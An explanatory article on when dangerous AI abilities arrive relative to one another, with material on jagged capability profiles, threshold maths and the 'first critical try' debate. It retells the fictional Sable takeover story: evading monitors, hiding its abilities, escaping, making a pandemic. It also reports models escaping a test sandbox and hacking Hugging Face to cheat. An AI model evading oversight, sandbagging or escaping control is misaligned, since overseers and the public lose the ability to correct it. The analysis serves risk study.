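# Uneven AI Capabilities and the Staggered Arrival of Dangerous Abilities

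## What counts as a dangerous capability, and why timing matters

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause or enable severe harm, either because a person misuses the system or because the system acts harmfully on its own. Examples include breaking into computer networks and guiding someone through making a biological weapon. AI systems improve at different rates on different tasks. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment from 2026, noted that leading systems can do well on hard tasks and still fail at simpler ones. The abilities that could make AI catastrophic might therefore reach dangerous levels together or years apart. If they arrive together, people have to finish preparing for all of them in advance. A staggered arrival lets people face each danger separately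 and prepare for the next, though they also live with the early dangers for longer.

### Five abilities

Most work on severe harm from AI concerns some version of these five abilities:

- Cyber offence is skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, which an attacker could use to shut down power and water plants.
- Biological and chemical weapons assistance is expert advice on producing and releasing such weapons, which could let a person without the training cause deaths on the scale of a pandemic.
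- Persuasion is skill at changing what people believe or do, which could swing an election cheaply or talk an AI company's own staff into getting around its safeguards.
- Autonomous replication is the ability of a system to copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control and pay for its own upkeep, after which nobody may be able to shut it down.
- Automation of AI research is the ability to do the work of the people who build AI systems, which could speed up progress so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready for them.

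*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of this kind. It focuses on harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable shock to the political order, and names nine capabilities. Five correspond roughly to the abilities above. The other four are deception, political strategy, long-horizon planning and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested. These four are probably best understood as aids, because a system that plans well and knows when people are watching can do more with its hacking skill.

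The five abilities are not equally alarming. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) tried to estimate roughly how much damage they could do. For biological weapons, he pointed to the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost the world economy. For a flood of new software exploits, he estimated only tens of billions of dollars a year, using the 2017 NotPetya attack (about $10 billion) as a reference point, and he thought the case for very high damage was weaker there. He found the harm from persuasion hard to quantify at all. He acknowledged that these estimates are informal, but they are a reason not to treat the arrival of each ability as equally serious.

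*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide by Carter Musheno from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a path to harm, no matter how impressive the skill is. Musheno compares the harm to a gate and the resources of whoever wants to cause it to a ladder. A state weapons programme already has much of its ladder, because it has scientists, laboratories, money and materials, while a lone amateur has almost none. An AI system that adds the same few rungs to both ladders may bring the state up to the gate and leave the amateur far below it. The claim that AI can help make a biological weapon therefore becomes true for different people at different times.

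### Thresholds and combinations

Developers nonetheless need a point at which to act. A capability threshold is a stated level of one dangerous capability at which a developer or evaluator judges severe harm plausible without safeguards. Karnofsky calls these levels tripwires because crossing one is supposed to trigger a response. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place or delay the model. Google's early threshold for biology, for instance, was a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". For autonomous replication, Anthropic tied one of its higher safety levels to AI that can unambiguously copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely. This wording appears in *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superhuman AI.

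Wording like "significantly enabling" is open to interpretation. To address this, Karnofsky proposed pairing each threshold with the hardest test that anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. Most tests in use when he wrote were far easier. A model that fails an easy test is clearly below the threshold, but one that passes may still be far below it. Until someone runs the hard test, careful evaluators could reasonably disagree about when an ability "arrives".

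A threshold concerns one ability, but Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several at once, and they called for research into which combinations would be worst. A catastrophic combination is a set of abilities that together are enough for a given catastrophe, but would not be enough if any one of them were missing.

This definition has a simple consequence for dates. Suppose a combination has *n* members, and that ability *i* reaches the level the catastrophe requires at time *t*ᵢ. Then:

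- the first member is in place at min(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ);
- the whole combination is in place at max(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ);
- the interval between them is the difference of the two.

If a catastrophe requires hacking, replication and weapons expertise, and AI acquires these capabilities in 2027, 2028 and 2031, the catastrophe becomes possible in 2031, four years after the first capability arrives. Acquiring hacking earlier would lengthen that gap, but the catastrophe would become possible sooner only if weapons expertise arrived earlier.

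Real cases are more complicated than this calculation. Shevlane and colleagues observed that a model's user can sometimes supply a missing ability, and that a model can outsource work to other people or AI systems. If the system in the example could hire a weapons expert in 2029, the relevant date would be 2029. The list of required abilities also depends on the catastrophe. A terrorist group that already has money, motive and a laboratory might need only advice from AI, while an AI system acting against everyone would need much more.

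### The first critical try

Among possible catastrophes, timing matters most for a takeover by an AI system whose goals conflict with human survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that humanity would get only one attempt at preventing such a takeover, and he used the phrase "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The first critical try is the first occasion on which a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could succeed in an irreversible takeover. Alignment is the work of preventing that difference in goals.

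Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, built their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* around this claim. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, gives their fullest account of the reasoning. Every experiment that people can survive takes place Before, on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the behaviour that matters comes After, once systems are strong enough. A system Before has no realistic option of taking over, and if it reasons correctly it knows this, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a trustworthy dictator by appointing him mock dictator of a town, where his neighbours can still overpower him. Researchers might try to trick a weaker system into believing that it could win, but a system that falls for the trick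 necessarily differs from one that sees a real opportunity and understands it in detail.

Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) offers a more careful version. It ties the critical try to the first moment when an AI system has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower all humans. From then on, safety depends on what the system chooses to do rather than on what it is able to do. The moment may pass unnoticed, and surviving it does not remove the risk, since a more powerful system may come next. Carlsmith also considers cases in which no single system could take over but several could if they worked together.

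He is less pessimistic about what developers can learn beforehand. He points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer settings that resemble the dangerous one closely enough. Developers might also learn from catching AI systems in failed takeover attempts.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, replied that he had never denied any of this. His argument does not require a sudden jump in ability or assume that earlier systems teach nothing. He points to the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA had learned a great deal from earlier missions and ground tests and had an excellent grasp of the physics, but this was not quite enough to prevent the loss. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that had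 collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightless flight, a condition that no test on Earth had faithfully reproduced.

Both sides accept that there may be a critical try and that people can learn before it, but they disagree about how much of that learning will apply to the critical try. Neither a space probe nor the moon landing can settle that question for AI. Critics such as Collier, whose review of the book is disputed in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, add that slow or continuous progress would give humanity more than one shot.

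### The Sable story

To make the danger concrete, Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a fictional AI called Sable, whose story SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells at length. A company called Galvanic finishes training Sable and sets it to work overnight on hard mathematics, using 200,000 specialised chips for sixteen hours. During the run, Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that Galvanic's monitors cannot read, and the alarms meant to detect thoughts of escape don't go off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem when the book appeared, but holds back to avoid attracting attention. It also arranges its thinking so that the next round of training will reinforce its plans in later copies.

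Galvanic then releases Sable to business customers. The copies steal the file that contains the model and obtain computing power through theft or fraud, and one copy begins running unobserved. Over the following months Sable befriends lonely people, runs scams, earns wages as a remote freelancer, influences lobbyists and sabotages rival AI projects. It builds a narrower biomedical system and uses it to design a virus. The resulting pandemic kills a tenth of humanity within six months, and the survivors come to depend on Sable's help with treatment and on robots to replace lost workers. Sable does not understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself until three years after its escape. It then becomes vastly more intelligent, and humanity goes extinct.

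All five abilities appear in the book's best-known takeover scenario, in a single system called Sable, and each makes up for a weakness in the others. Sable escapes by hacking, keeps running by replicating itself, and uses persuasion to gain access to people and laboratories. The abilities also arrive at different times. Sable has most of what it needs from the start or within months, but its early attempt at self-improvement fails because it cannot alter itself without risking a change to its own goals.

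The three years are not a forecast. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, also on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events, and that they found a direct leap to superintelligence just as believable. They present only the ending as a prediction. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a film version that makes Sable more like existing language models, on the view that the danger does not depend on a major technical breakthrough. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects less to Sable than to the world around it, in which Galvanic does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years.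 The story illustrates how a combination could work, but it is not evidence about how soon the parts would come together or whether people would fail to intervene as they did.

### Weeks or years

Suppose first that all five abilities cross their thresholds within a few weeks. A developer finds none of the five in a model tested in spring and all of them by summer. The only warnings come from weaker models that lack all five, so people must have learned whatever they know about controlling dangerous systems from systems that were not very dangerous. Developers and governments have little time to correct mistakes. Shevlane and colleagues note that evaluation before release takes time, and some of the protections that Karnofsky lists, such as guarding a model against theft by a foreign state, take long preparation and perhaps new inventions. A government could hardly pass a law in a few weeks.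 One advantage of this schedule is that anyone who sees one ability arrive knows to expect the rest almost immediately.

Suppose the same five crossings are spread over several years, with cyber offence first and the last ability four or five years behind. People would see AI systems do real damage while a takeover was still out of reach, and they could change course. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that is good at fraud, in which early losses would push banks to invest in detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the damage grew very large. Regulators and developers would get practice at handling one danger before the next arrived. But they would also have to live with that danger for years, and any one of the five abilities could do severe harm on its own. If little happened for a long time after the first crossing, people might also decide that the warnings had been exaggerated.

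The longer schedule is not enough by itself to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because nobody will have tested a system with all the abilities before the last one arrives. The extra years give researchers more chances to study systems with some of the abilities. How useful that is depends on how much of what they learn applies to a system with all of them, which is disputed. The actual schedule could also fall between the two extremes, with two or three abilities arriving close together and another much later.

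### Existence, availability and use

People who disagree about when an ability arrived often mean different things by "arrived". They may mean that the ability exists in a laboratory, that it is widely available, or that a person or system has used it to do harm. These dates may be years apart.

Existence is the hardest to observe from outside, and even developers can miss it. A model's performance varies with its instructions, tools, time and the user's skill, so a weak test result may only mean that nobody has yet found how to elicit the ability. Availability usually begins with release, which Shevlane and colleagues say greatly increases a model's exposure to the outside world and therefore the possible risk, but it can also begin with theft. A company can delay availability by keeping a model in-house, or limit it by training the model to refuse certain requests, though users have often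 found ways around such refusals. Use also requires things the model does not provide. Musheno points out that a system that writes propaganda does not come with an audience that trusts it, and one that explains how to enrich uranium does not supply the centrifuges. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk of biological and chemical weapons, given the practical barriers to making them, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

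For misuse, the three dates normally fall in that order, but they may not when a system acts on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the test. No customer was involved. Delaying a release protects well against a criminal who needs access to the model, but much less against a misaligned system already running inside the company.

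The order in which two abilities arrive can also depend on which date one counts. Suppose a laboratory has a model with strong hacking skills in 2027 but withholds it until 2030, while an unusually persuasive model appears in 2028 and goes on sale the same year. Hacking arrives first if one counts from when each model exists, and persuasion if one counts from when each is released. An election official worried about misuse would care about the 2028 release, while the laboratory's security staff would have to deal with the hacking model from 2027.

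## What a jagged capability profile is and why it occurs

The strengths and weaknesses of AI systems are often hard to guess. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that the fictional Sable held back from solving. A few days later *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that models from several leading companies still make mistakes on questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

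A jagged capability profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that does not follow what humans find easy or hard. Researchers also use "jagged" for other irregularities. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists cases where larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tests and where more reasoning lowers accuracy. Of these irregularities, unevenness across tasks matters most for the order in which abilities arrive.

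### The consulting experiment

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4 as of April 2023, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it.

About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced answers that graders scored about 32% higher. The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60%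 of those with GPT-4 and training. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong.

The experiment does not measure how much consulting work GPT-4 was bad at, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks within and beyond its abilities, and only one was beyond them. It also tested people using GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone, so the wrong answers are partly due to consultants trusting it too much. Its lasting result is that two tasks can look about equally hard to experienced professionals even though AI improves their work on one and worsens it on the other.

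### A human yardstick

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind preprint by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), treats a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people. Jaggedness is therefore a difference between AI and humans, and unevenness alone does not make a system jagged, since people are uneven too. Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made a similar point in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. She said people assume that whatever is difficult for them must be difficult for anything, when the difficulty is partly a product of their own evolution.

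How capable a model looks also depends on which people it is compared with. A model that looks brilliant at programming next to the average adult may look ordinary next to a professional. Morris and colleagues suggest using expert programmers as the comparison for cybersecurity, which makes sense if the worry is that AI will do what only experts could do before.

Tests designed for people can mislead for a related reason. Someone who passes an advanced biology exam can almost certainly count the tubes in a rack, so the exam doesn't test counting. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that a job may demand a "hidden" capability of this kind that an AI system does not reliably have. A high exam score is therefore weaker evidence of practical ability for a model than for a person.

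### Unreliability and narrowness

Jaggedness differs from unreliability, which means sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing at the same task. To separate the two, Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants and ran 18 models on them repeatedly. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and solved every family when one success was enough. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Most of their remaining failures therefore came from inconsistency rather than lack of ability. These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because every family was based on a prompt that at least one model had already failed.

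Jaggedness and unreliability can be hard to tell apart in practice. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one prompt correctly and then confidently answer another, nearly identical one incorrectly. One could call this jaggedness on a very small scale or just unreliability.

Unreliability limits a dangerous ability less when the system can try again. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) observes that best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, and worst-case performance when one failure can be catastrophic. For example, a hacking tool that works one time in ten has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting in at least once in twenty independent attempts. But a system that must complete twenty steps in a row without a mistake, and gets each one right nine times in ten, will finish only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A fairly unreliable model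 could therefore be dangerous if it can keep trying, but nearly harmless if every step has to succeed.

A jagged system also differs from a narrow one, such as a chess program that is superhuman at chess and can do nothing else. A jagged language model has at least some competence at almost everything, so it may only need to get better at things it already does badly, whereas a narrow system would need other systems or people to supply whole abilities.

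### Measuring jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose giving the same set of tasks to a model and to a group of people, and expressing the model's result on each task in human standard deviations:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the model's score on task *i*, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are the average and standard deviation of the human scores. A result of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations better than the average person in the group. Anything beyond a chosen limit, such as 3 or −3, counts as the limit, so that one extreme result does not swamp the others. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these results over all *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their average:

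*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²]

*J* is zero for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at everything.

Morris and colleagues illustrated the method with two Google models that newer ones have since overtaken. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on competition mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, which gives a *J* of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, and *J* fell to 0.91 because the weaker skill had improved more. Two tasks are far too few to show that Gemini became less jagged overall. The two scores also use different human comparison groups, since only the mathematics score compares the model with experts.

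An evaluator must also decide which tasks to include. Morris and colleagues describe three options: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, and the work that people actually use AI for. The list of cognitive abilities is short, but it may be unclear what a score means for real tasks. Scores on practical skills are easier to interpret, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 such skills. The third option depends on usage data, which always arrive late.

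*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) develops the cognitive option further. It lists ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and proposes reporting the percentage of a sample of adults that a system outperforms on each. None of these faculties is a dangerous ability on its own, but several contribute to dangerous abilities. Some still lack good tests, including social cognition, which matters for persuasion.

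The table gives invented results for two systems, in human standard deviations, to show why the spread matters as well as the average. People cannot copy themselves, so the replication result would have to come from related tasks such as setting up and paying for servers.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1 | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | 1 | 2 |
| Persuasion | 1 | 1 |
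| Autonomous replication | 1 | 0 |
| Biological and chemical weapons assistance | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Jaggedness index *J* | 0 | 1.41 |

Suppose that every capability threshold lies at 2, and that both systems gain one standard deviation a year on everything. System A will cross all five thresholds together a year from now. System B crossed the threshold for cyber offence a year ago and is crossing the one for AI research now. It will cross the other three in one, two and three years, so four years separate its first crossing from its last. Someone who looked only at the average would consider the two systems equally dangerous today.

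Some real thresholds may be higher than others. If one kind of harm takes expert skill and another only a competent amateur's, even a system equally capable at everything would cross the two thresholds at different times. The limit on extreme scores also hides differences in ability. With a limit of 3, a model 3 standard deviations above people at hacking gets the same score as one 10 above, though the second could be far more dangerous.

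### Four causes

The general explanation for jaggedness is that people and AI systems acquire skills differently. Evolution shaped human abilities, while developers train models on whatever data and rewards they can supply. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) models jaggedness mathematically as the result of limited training effort, where more effort for some skills leaves less for others, but it does not test the theory on real systems. Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives four causes that are more specific and suggest which dangerous abilities should come first.

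**Some answers are easier to check than others.** Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best when a computer can check the result. This is why mathematics and programming have advanced so quickly. Kruer's *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026) points out that a theorem already specifies exactly what would count as proving it. Progress was still uneven in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, updated its measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

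This cause favours cyber offence, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. The technical part of autonomous replication is also easy to check, since a copy is either running or not. AI research is split between engineering, where a program can measure whether a change helped, and choosing what to study, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. Persuasion is also mixed, because a survey can record that someone changed their mind after a conversation, but finding out whether the change lasted is slow. Weapons assistance should lag, because a model can practise on written biology questions but only laboratory work can fully test its advice.

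**The context for some tasks is already written down.** A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown and has to know which guidance is out of date, which office makes exceptions and whom to call. None of this takes extraordinary intellect, but little of it is written down in one place.

If missing context is a serious obstacle, models should do much worse in workplaces than on self-contained tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a large gap in the length of tasks that AI could handle at an 80% success rate. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. The comparison does not isolate the effect of missing context, since real work is also harder to check.

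Cyber offence benefits again, because the code of much widely used software is public. AI research has its code and results in writing, but Naam's figures come from AI companies themselves, so something is missing even there. Persuasion should come early in one-to-one text conversations, which Toner thinks AI already handles well, and later when it means managing a group with competing interests. A replicating system could read technical manuals but would also have to deal with unfamiliar companies and their rules. Weapons work depends on practical laboratory knowledge that people often learn by watching someone else, so it should lag for this reason too.

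**Some settings contain people who want the AI to fail.** Scientists who use a model in their own laboratory want it to succeed, but a model that is open to the internet may meet people who plant hidden instructions to mislead it, and a military model faces an enemy with every reason to do so. Judged by this factor alone, dangerous abilities in AI research should arrive early. So should the ability to give weapons advice, at least to users who have got past the developer's safeguards, because nobody else in the conversation is trying to confuse the model. Persuasion faces opposition from rival campaigns and from platforms that remove fake accounts. Cyber offence and autonomous replication should arrive later, since network defenders would resist an attack and the developer would try to shut down escaped copies. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that opposition hinders hacking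 less than this argument implies.

**Some work is physical.** Toner's husband is a chemist whose research involves building parts, finding out why they don't quite fit and building them again. She doubts that an AI without hands-on experience could advise him as well as a scientist with decades in the laboratory. Robots already do the physical work in some materials research, so this obstacle varies even within a single science. Weapons assistance should again lag behind the other four abilities. Those need computers, electricity and internet access, which already exist and which a system can use remotely.

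The predictions for each ability look like this:

| Ability | Checking | Context | Adversaries | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Lead | Lead | Lag | Lead |
| Automation of AI research | Mixed | Mixed | Lead | Lead |
| Persuasion | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Lead |
| Autonomous replication | Lead | Mixed | Lag | Lead |
| Biological and chemical weapons assistance | Lag | Lag | Lead | Lag |

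Based on the four causes together, dangerous abilities should arrive first in cyber offence and AI research, and last in weapons assistance. This order is rough, because Toner does not say how much each cause should count, and a single severe obstacle could outweigh three advantages. The weapons forecast applies mainly to an AI system working alone, since a trained person with a laboratory could do the physical work and supply the missing context.

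Toner's list may also be incomplete. Ethan Mollick, who co-authored the consulting experiment, adds in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing) that, unlike people, language models do not permanently learn from new tasks. This would probably be a greater handicap for a system trying to survive on its own for months than for one looking for a software flaw in an afternoon.

### Whether jaggedness will last

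Many people expect the gaps to close. Toner describes two versions of this view. In one, companies will soon have "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a human employee can do through a computer. Almost by definition, such a system could have no serious weakness in office work. In the other, AI will automate AI research and then use that ability to fix its remaining weaknesses. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to endure, but they concede that a sufficiently advanced system might fix itself this way.

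Some evidence supports this view. Language models were well known to be weak at mathematics until developers concentrated on it. Mollick argues that companies work on whatever is holding their systems back, so a weakness can persist for years and then disappear suddenly. Coey notes that AI has also steadily improved at abilities that evolution favoured in humans, such as recognising faces and understanding what others think, and sees little reason why scientific judgement should be an exception.

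Toner replies that the causes of jaggedness she identifies will not necessarily disappear as models improve. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive soon, but she objects to skipping straight to that end point. She suspects that less complete systems may already have transformed the economy by the time a true drop-in worker exists. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, similarly argues that no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Toner told ChinaTalk that lasting jaggedness would make a very fast takeoff, such as ten years of progress in six months, less likely, but that she was not certain the jaggedness would last.

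Her case is stronger for some causes than for others. Better training methods might teach models to handle tasks that are hard to check, and companies could write down more of their context. But an automated researcher would still have to wait for physical experiments, and adversaries would keep adapting to whatever it built. On this reasoning, weapons assistance is the ability most likely to keep lagging. In May 2026, Coey judged that the gap between AI's best and worst performance was still growing, because the best kept improving while the worst remained well below human level.

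Even if AI capabilities stay jagged, a dangerous ability would not stay out of reach forever. Mollick discusses an argument by the writer Tomas Pueyo that AI could stay relatively bad at something and still become better at it than any human, because human ability is mostly fixed while AI keeps improving. Mollick doubts that this will happen across all human work, but a catastrophe may need only a few abilities. In the invented example, System B crosses its last threshold after three years while remaining just as jagged as it was at the start, if one ignores the limit on extreme scores.

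## What makes abilities arrive together or apart

The invented Systems A and B had the same threshold for every ability and improved equally fast at everything, so only differences in starting level could make abilities arrive at different times. Real abilities may also differ in how fast they improve and in how good a system must be at them to be dangerous. A short formula shows how each of these factors affects the gap between arrival times, and helps explain why AI test scores mostly rise together even though some abilities trail others by years.

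### The arrival-date formula

Suppose that ability *i* is at level *a*ᵢ today, grows by *b*ᵢ a year, and becomes dangerous at level *θ*ᵢ, its capability threshold. The number of years until it arrives is the distance left to cover divided by the speed:

*T*ᵢ = (*θ*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) / *b*ᵢ

A negative result means that the ability has already arrived. The gap between two abilities is then

*T*₂ − *T*₁ = (*θ*₂ − *a*₂) / *b*₂ − (*θ*₁ − *a*₁) / *b*₁

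For example, an ability that starts at 40, gains 10 points a year and becomes dangerous at 60 will arrive in two years. The table shows when a second ability arrives if it is identical to the first or differs in one respect.

| Second ability | Start | Threshold | Growth per year | Arrives after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 40 | 60 | 10 | 2 years | None |
| Higher threshold | 40 | 80 | 10 | 4 years | 2 years |
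| Lower start | 20 | 60 | 10 | 4 years | 2 years |
| Slower growth | 40 | 60 | 5 | 4 years | 2 years |

Any of the three differences can cause the same delay, so someone who knows only the two arrival dates can't tell which one caused it. The cause matters for forecasting because a developer who trains harder on the second ability can change its growth rate, but not how much skill the harm requires.

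Faster progress shortens the calendar time between arrivals. If every growth rate doubles, the first ability arrives after one year instead of two, and the late ones after two years instead of four, so the gaps shrink from two years to one. In general, multiplying all the rates by *k* divides every arrival time and every gap by *k* without changing the order.

Faster progress narrows the gap between two abilities' arrivals only if the slower ability speeds up too. If the first is two years away and the second is four, doubling only the first's growth rate makes it arrive after one year and widens the gap from two years to three.

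The formula assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, which a breakthrough or a bottleneck could change. A real forecast would also give a range of dates, since all three inputs are uncertain.

### A worked example with a real index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score per model. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year.

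If two abilities both improve in step with the index, which rises 14 points a year, and their thresholds are 7 points apart, AI crosses the second threshold six months after the first. If the thresholds are 28 points apart, the gap is two years. The 7 and 28 points are illustrative, because the index doesn't show where hacking or weapons advice becomes dangerous.

| Pace of progress | Thresholds 7 points apart | Thresholds 28 points apart |
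|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 14 months | 4 years 8 months |
| 14 points a year | 6 months | 2 years |
| 28 points a year | 3 months | 1 year |

Anthropic may already be progressing at something like the fastest pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Applied loosely to the 14-point trend, that range would shorten a two-year gap to about 8 to 18 months.

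Outsiders can't easily check the evidence for this because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence but thought AI had probably caused much of the speed-up.

A 28-point difference is easier to picture in terms of task length. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of software tasks that AI could handle. At that rate, a gain of 7 points corresponds to tasks about 2.6 times as long, and 28 points to tasks nearly 50 times as long. If one kind of harm required a system that could do one-hour tasks, the kind 28 points higher would require one that could do tasks that take a person more than a working week.

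### How reliable an ability must be

The index also shows why the reliability that a harm requires can affect the order of arrival. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). Going from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

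Two dangerous abilities that behaved like these benchmarks would reach 50% success on the same day. If the harm required 80% success, the ability resembling ARC-AGI would arrive about nine months before the other. That ability would instead arrive about nine months after the other if 20% were enough, as it might be for a hacking tool that can make repeated attempts. Evaluators who agree on every test result could therefore disagree about which ability comes first, because they assume the harm requires different success rates.

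Forecasting with any scale like this faces a more basic objection. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The essay argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, and that the apparent acceleration in 2024 may be partly an artefact of measurement. This matters more for forecasts than for dates already past. A model crosses a threshold on the same day however the scale is numbered, but progress that looks like a straight line on one scale will curve on another.

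### Evidence that abilities rise together

In the worked example, both abilities followed a single index. This is reasonable to the extent that AI has a general factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The idea comes from research on human intelligence, where people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for such patterns in 77 language models. Their benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and several other skills. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

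The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the test scores, while the other two emphasised reasoning and programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ruan and colleagues could also predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks, using only simpler tests and results from weaker models.

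Other researchers found different numbers of factors. Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of performance on two collections of benchmarks, while Burnell and others extracted three factors that together explained 82% on a third collection. The number evidently depends on the choice of tests, and all of these studies used models and benchmarks that are now old.

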